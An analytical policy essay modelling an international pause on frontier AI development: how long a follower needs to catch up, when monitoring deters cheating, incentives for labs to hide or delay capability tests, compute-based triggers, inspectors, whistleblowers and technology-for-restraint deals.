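The July letter had quickly drawn criticism. According to the AI Daily Brief, critics mainly complained that the companies wanted rules that suited them, were showing off their virtue, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected the same day, though Meta's chief AI scientist had signed. He argued that preaching AI doom and centralising control was more dangerous, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026)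 ("Over a thousand people in the AI industry petition the US government for a way to control the speed of AI development").

The complaint about self-serving rules has some force, because a pause would freeze the ranking of companies as well as countries. But a rival state might accept a pause regardless of who profits from it. Semafor reported that critics of Plan A also reject the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. Even a modest chance of disaster could justify a pause, though.

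The objection about China matters most for warnings. Leavy (2026) states it in the title: *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei had written in an earlier essay that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies slowed down, and that he saw no way to convince them to stop. This is a strong argument against a unilateral slowdown, but a weaker one against a pause that ends if China refuses inspection. China could still use such a pause to start a secret project while American laboratories stood still. The danger depends on how long that project would need to catch up.

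### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that advances in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = own research + *δ* × gap.

The second term is *diffusion*, or what the follower learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month. When the leader stops, diffusion weakens as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn.

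For example, suppose the gap is 100 units, *δ* is 0.133 and the follower's own research adds 3.4 units a month. The follower begins by advancing 13.3 + 3.4 = 16.7 units a month, so it is about six months behind. By the time the gap is 50, it advances only 10 units a month. If its own research stays at the same speed,

time to catch up = ln(1 + *δ* × gap ÷ own research) ÷ *δ* = ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133 = 12 months.

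A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. In the full model the follower's own research speeds up, so Gan uses a lower *δ* of 0.106 to keep the catch-up time at 12 months. Diffusion then supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

The six-month and 12-month figures are both judgements from the AI Futures Project. The six-month figure agrees with the measured lags of Chinese open-weight models in hacking. Nobody can check the 12-month figure, because no leader has ever stopped.

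If the figures are roughly right, the United States could report a crossing, stop at once and wait several months for China's answer without losing its lead. This partly supports the critics who said the companies could stop by themselves. But a single company could not wait that long, because its American competitors are much closer behind it than China is.

In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause. The small difference between the last two figures depends on the assumption that the first country to finish also makes the other's AI safe. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 94% if only the leader pauses. It is still 79% if both pause for two years, because the follower later finishes with weaker safety research.

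### How long an agreement could last

Gan then asks whether two governments would keep to a 36-month pause that each could break in secret. In the model, each government values its own survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at 4, and expects half the control if both pause or both develop. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops and 40% if both do. Developing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

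| What a country does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Advances secretly and gets away with it | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pauses while the rival pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Races while the rival races | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. If monitors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and the cheat's payoff falls to 1.0. Cheating no longer pays if

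chance of being caught × 1.0 + chance of escaping × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which requires a 32% chance of being caught. Monitors can miss two cheats in three and still deter cheating, but they have to find the others before the cheat catches up. If it can catch up faster, they must search harder, which costs more. Neither government will pay more than 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, its whole gain from the agreement. At Gan's assumed price for monitoring, 1.5 buys enough only if catching up takes at least 6.9 months.

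The time a cheating follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months, but one that starts after a year needs 8.6, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

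| Terms of the agreement | Catch-up time needed, in months | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. In this example, it cuts the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. The calculation stops applying at 31.8 months, because the pause then has only 4.2 months left and the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up.

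These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and Gan also chose the cost of monitoring. The dates also change a great deal with other inputs. If governments perceived risks as high as those in the main scenario, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting, even after a rival cheated, than to restart a deadly race. Its threat to restart would then not be credible for six months, and cooperation could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, cooperation would fail almost immediately. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, far beyond any date in the table.

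The model also leaves out false alarms, and it ignores the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Its most useful result is probably that a pause becomes harder to keep as chips accumulate. A limit on new chips could therefore make a pause last longer.

News of a large lead has two effects in this model. The follower needs longer to catch up, which gives monitors more time. But the follower may also conclude that it would lose a race, and a country that expects little control has less to gain from freezing things as they are. If the leader would win 60% of the control instead of 50%, the last month of cooperation falls from 18.9 to 2.9. Gan calculates the two effects separately, so it is unclear which would be larger.

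### When the leader gains by hiding a crossing

The calculations so far assume that the leader has already stopped. If its own report starts the pause, the leader can avoid pausing by not reporting.

Let *G* be what the leader gains from a mutual pause, mainly through lower risk, and *L* the value of the lead it gives up by stopping. If it conceals the crossing, others find out with probability *q* and impose a penalty *S*. Reporting is then worth *G* − *L*, and concealment is worth −*q* × *S*. The leader reports only if

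*G* + *q* × *S* ≥ *L*.

With invented values of *G* = 3, *S* = 10 and *L* = 5, the expected penalty must make up a shortfall of 2, so *q* must be at least 20%. The table shows how this minimum changes with the crossing and the penalty.

| Situation | *G* | *L* | *S* | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20% |
| The crossing is mainly a danger to its owner | 6 | 5 | 10 | None |
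| The model automates AI research | 3 | 12 | 10 | 90% |
| The penalty is weak | 3 | 5 | 2 | 100% |

A leader would willingly report a model that its own engineers can't control, because the leader wants the pause too. It has the most to lose by reporting that a model can do the work of AI researchers, which is also the capability a rival would most want to hear about.

Americans who favour a slowdown can still value the lead highly. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that the main task for America and its allies was "to avoid squandering our advantage". An official who agrees will assign *L* a high value, even if they also want a global pause.

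The penalty may be hard to impose. A rival's simplest response is to start racing again, which hurts the leader only if the rival can still catch up. If the hidden model has already made the leader much stronger, *S* may be close to zero when the rival finds out. The rival therefore has to discover the model early. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing survives hidden progress only if the lag before discovery is short.

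A 20% chance of discovery seems easy to reach for a private laboratory, because many employees talk to reporters and the laboratories' defences against spies are weak. A small military project would be much harder to discover. Poor security at AI companies makes this kind of concealment less attractive, though it is dangerous in most other ways.

The pause also depends on the rival accepting it. If the rival refuses, the leader carries on, having lost no more than it would have by giving an ordinary warning.

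### Not testing, or testing late

A duty to report already gives developers a reason to test less, and an automatic pause strengthens it. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of having crossed the threshold. With the values above, a developer that tests and reports honestly expects to lose 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 1. A developer that skips the test loses nothing, unless the agreement also punishes skipping. If the penalty is 10, inspectors would have to catch one skipped test in ten for the expected penalty to match the expected loss from testing.

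Inspectors should be able to detect a skipped test more easily than a hidden result, because they can compare a list of models with a list of completed tests without seeing how any model performed. Most developers would also run some tests anyway, since they don't want a model that attacks their servers. But a developer can test half-heartedly, for example by giving the model one attempt and no tools, and then truthfully report that the model failed.

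Testing late is even more tempting, because training takes months. If a model crosses the threshold in March and the developer first tests it in June, the developer has three more months of progress when the pause begins. It also enters the pause with a finished model, whereas a developer that tested during training would have to stop with a partly trained one. An agreement could require tests after fixed amounts of training and date the crossing from the first version of the model that crosses the threshold. Developers would need to save earlier versions so that inspectors could test them later.

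### The model that remains

A pause prevents stronger models, but the owner still has the one that crossed the threshold. The rival will probably want that model deleted, but the owner can't yet prove the deletion. As Barnett explains, ordinary training spreads copies of a model's weights over many chips and saves more copies along the way. Even with tamper-proof records of the training, the owner might extract the weights from its own secure hardware, and could do so more easily than an outside thief.

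Barnett would respond by monitoring what the developer runs on its chips and watching for copies of the model leaving the building, but someone may have removed a copy before the monitoring began.

The rival could ask the leader to promise not to secretly use the model against it, but that promise is hard to believe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that a government that is careful today may behave differently once AI has made it far stronger, when damage to its reputation would seem small compared with the gains from breaking its word. The officials who made the promise may also have left office or changed their minds. An aggressive government could also pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to attack.

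Patell and Guest think a promise of restraint is more believable if the adversary isn't sure that such dominance is possible, or expects to catch up eventually. The promise then only has to reassure the adversary somewhat, and for a limited time.

### Triggers that bind both countries

The simplest way to make reporting attractive is to reduce *L*, what the reporter loses. If only the country that reports a crossing has to stop, its rival can use the pause to catch up, so *L* is the whole lead. If both countries have to stop no matter which one reports, the leader keeps its present lead and loses only what it would have added. In the example, reducing *L* from 5 to 3 would make reporting worthwhile even if nobody could discover concealment.

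Such a trigger also tempts the follower to cheat, since a country that is behind could stop the leader by announcing a crossing it hasn't made. The agreement would therefore need a shared test, run in front of inspectors from both sides, before a report took effect. Each country would also have to decide beforehand how much of a model the other's inspectors could see.

A trigger based on computing power doesn't rely on the developer to disclose a crossing. Barnett's plan forbids training runs above a set amount of computing power, with compliance checked by monitoring chips. Inspectors can count chips without knowing what any model can do, and the developer can't avoid the limit by skipping a test.

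But the limit has to keep falling. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years at the low rate and 28 at the high rate, which is far too few to find. Barnett would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Research is harder to monitor than chips, and restricting it would probably require regular interviews with researchers.

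### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Evaluators or inspectors working inside a laboratory can raise the chance that a hidden crossing is discovered. Amodei's embedded evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Barnett suggests stationing government inspectors at the laboratory permanently, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

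Under an agreement with China, an evaluator who finds a hidden crossing doesn't help Beijing if they may tell only the company or Washington. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from its October assessment, so a reliable arrangement would need to prevent companies and governments from removing at least the finding on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

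Less intrusive methods are better at checking a pause than at finding a crossing. Satellite pictures, electricity supplies and sales records may reveal hidden chips, according to Barnett, but they can't show what a model has learned to do. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the AI services they already use.

Employees who are free to speak can make concealment risky at little cost. Suppose 50 people know about a hidden crossing, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. Then

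chance that at least one reports = 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22%,

just above the 20% needed in the example. If only 20 people know, the chance is below 10%, so a government that wanted to hide a crossing would keep the group small. Barnett counts whistleblower protection among the minimum steps governments should take.

More than 1,300 employees signed the July letter, which suggests that many would take a warning seriously. But signing a letter that one's employer endorses is much easier than exposing the employer's secrets. In either country, an employee who told a foreign government about a secret model could face prosecution for espionage. The agreement would have to make it legal to report to a domestic regulator or a joint body, and each side would have to believe that the other's employees could report safely. American officials might doubt that Chinese employees could, even if Chinese law protected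 them.

### Technology in return for restraint

A leader can also make the pause worth more to its rival. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager proposed that a leader share technology with states that are behind, in return for those states giving up racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them to check that they aren't building weapons.

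Gan's equations can show roughly what such an exchange might achieve, though Gan does not use them for this. In the case where the leader would win 60% of the control, cooperation holds only until month 2.9. If the leader gives the follower benefits worth 0.3 for as long as it keeps the pause, the follower's payoff from pausing rises from 2.14 to 2.44, and the leader's falls from 2.86 to 2.56. Both still do much better than they would by racing. The follower now has less reason to cheat and will pay for more monitoring, so the catch-up time needed falls from 11.2 months to about 7.6. Cooperation can then hold until about month 16.

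The choice of technology matters because anything that improves the follower's own models also shortens the time it needs to catch up, which undoes part of the benefit. Safety methods are better in this respect, and so are repairs like those Project Glasswing kept from Chinese companies. A leader could also let the follower use its models for medicine or science through the leader's own servers, so that the leader keeps the weights and can cut off access if the follower breaks the agreement.

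But the follower has to trust that the leader won't cut off access for some other reason. Washington cited only undefined national security concerns for its June order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A Chinese official who remembers that order might ask for something Washington can't take back, such as chips, which the Americans left out of their proposal for the incident channel.
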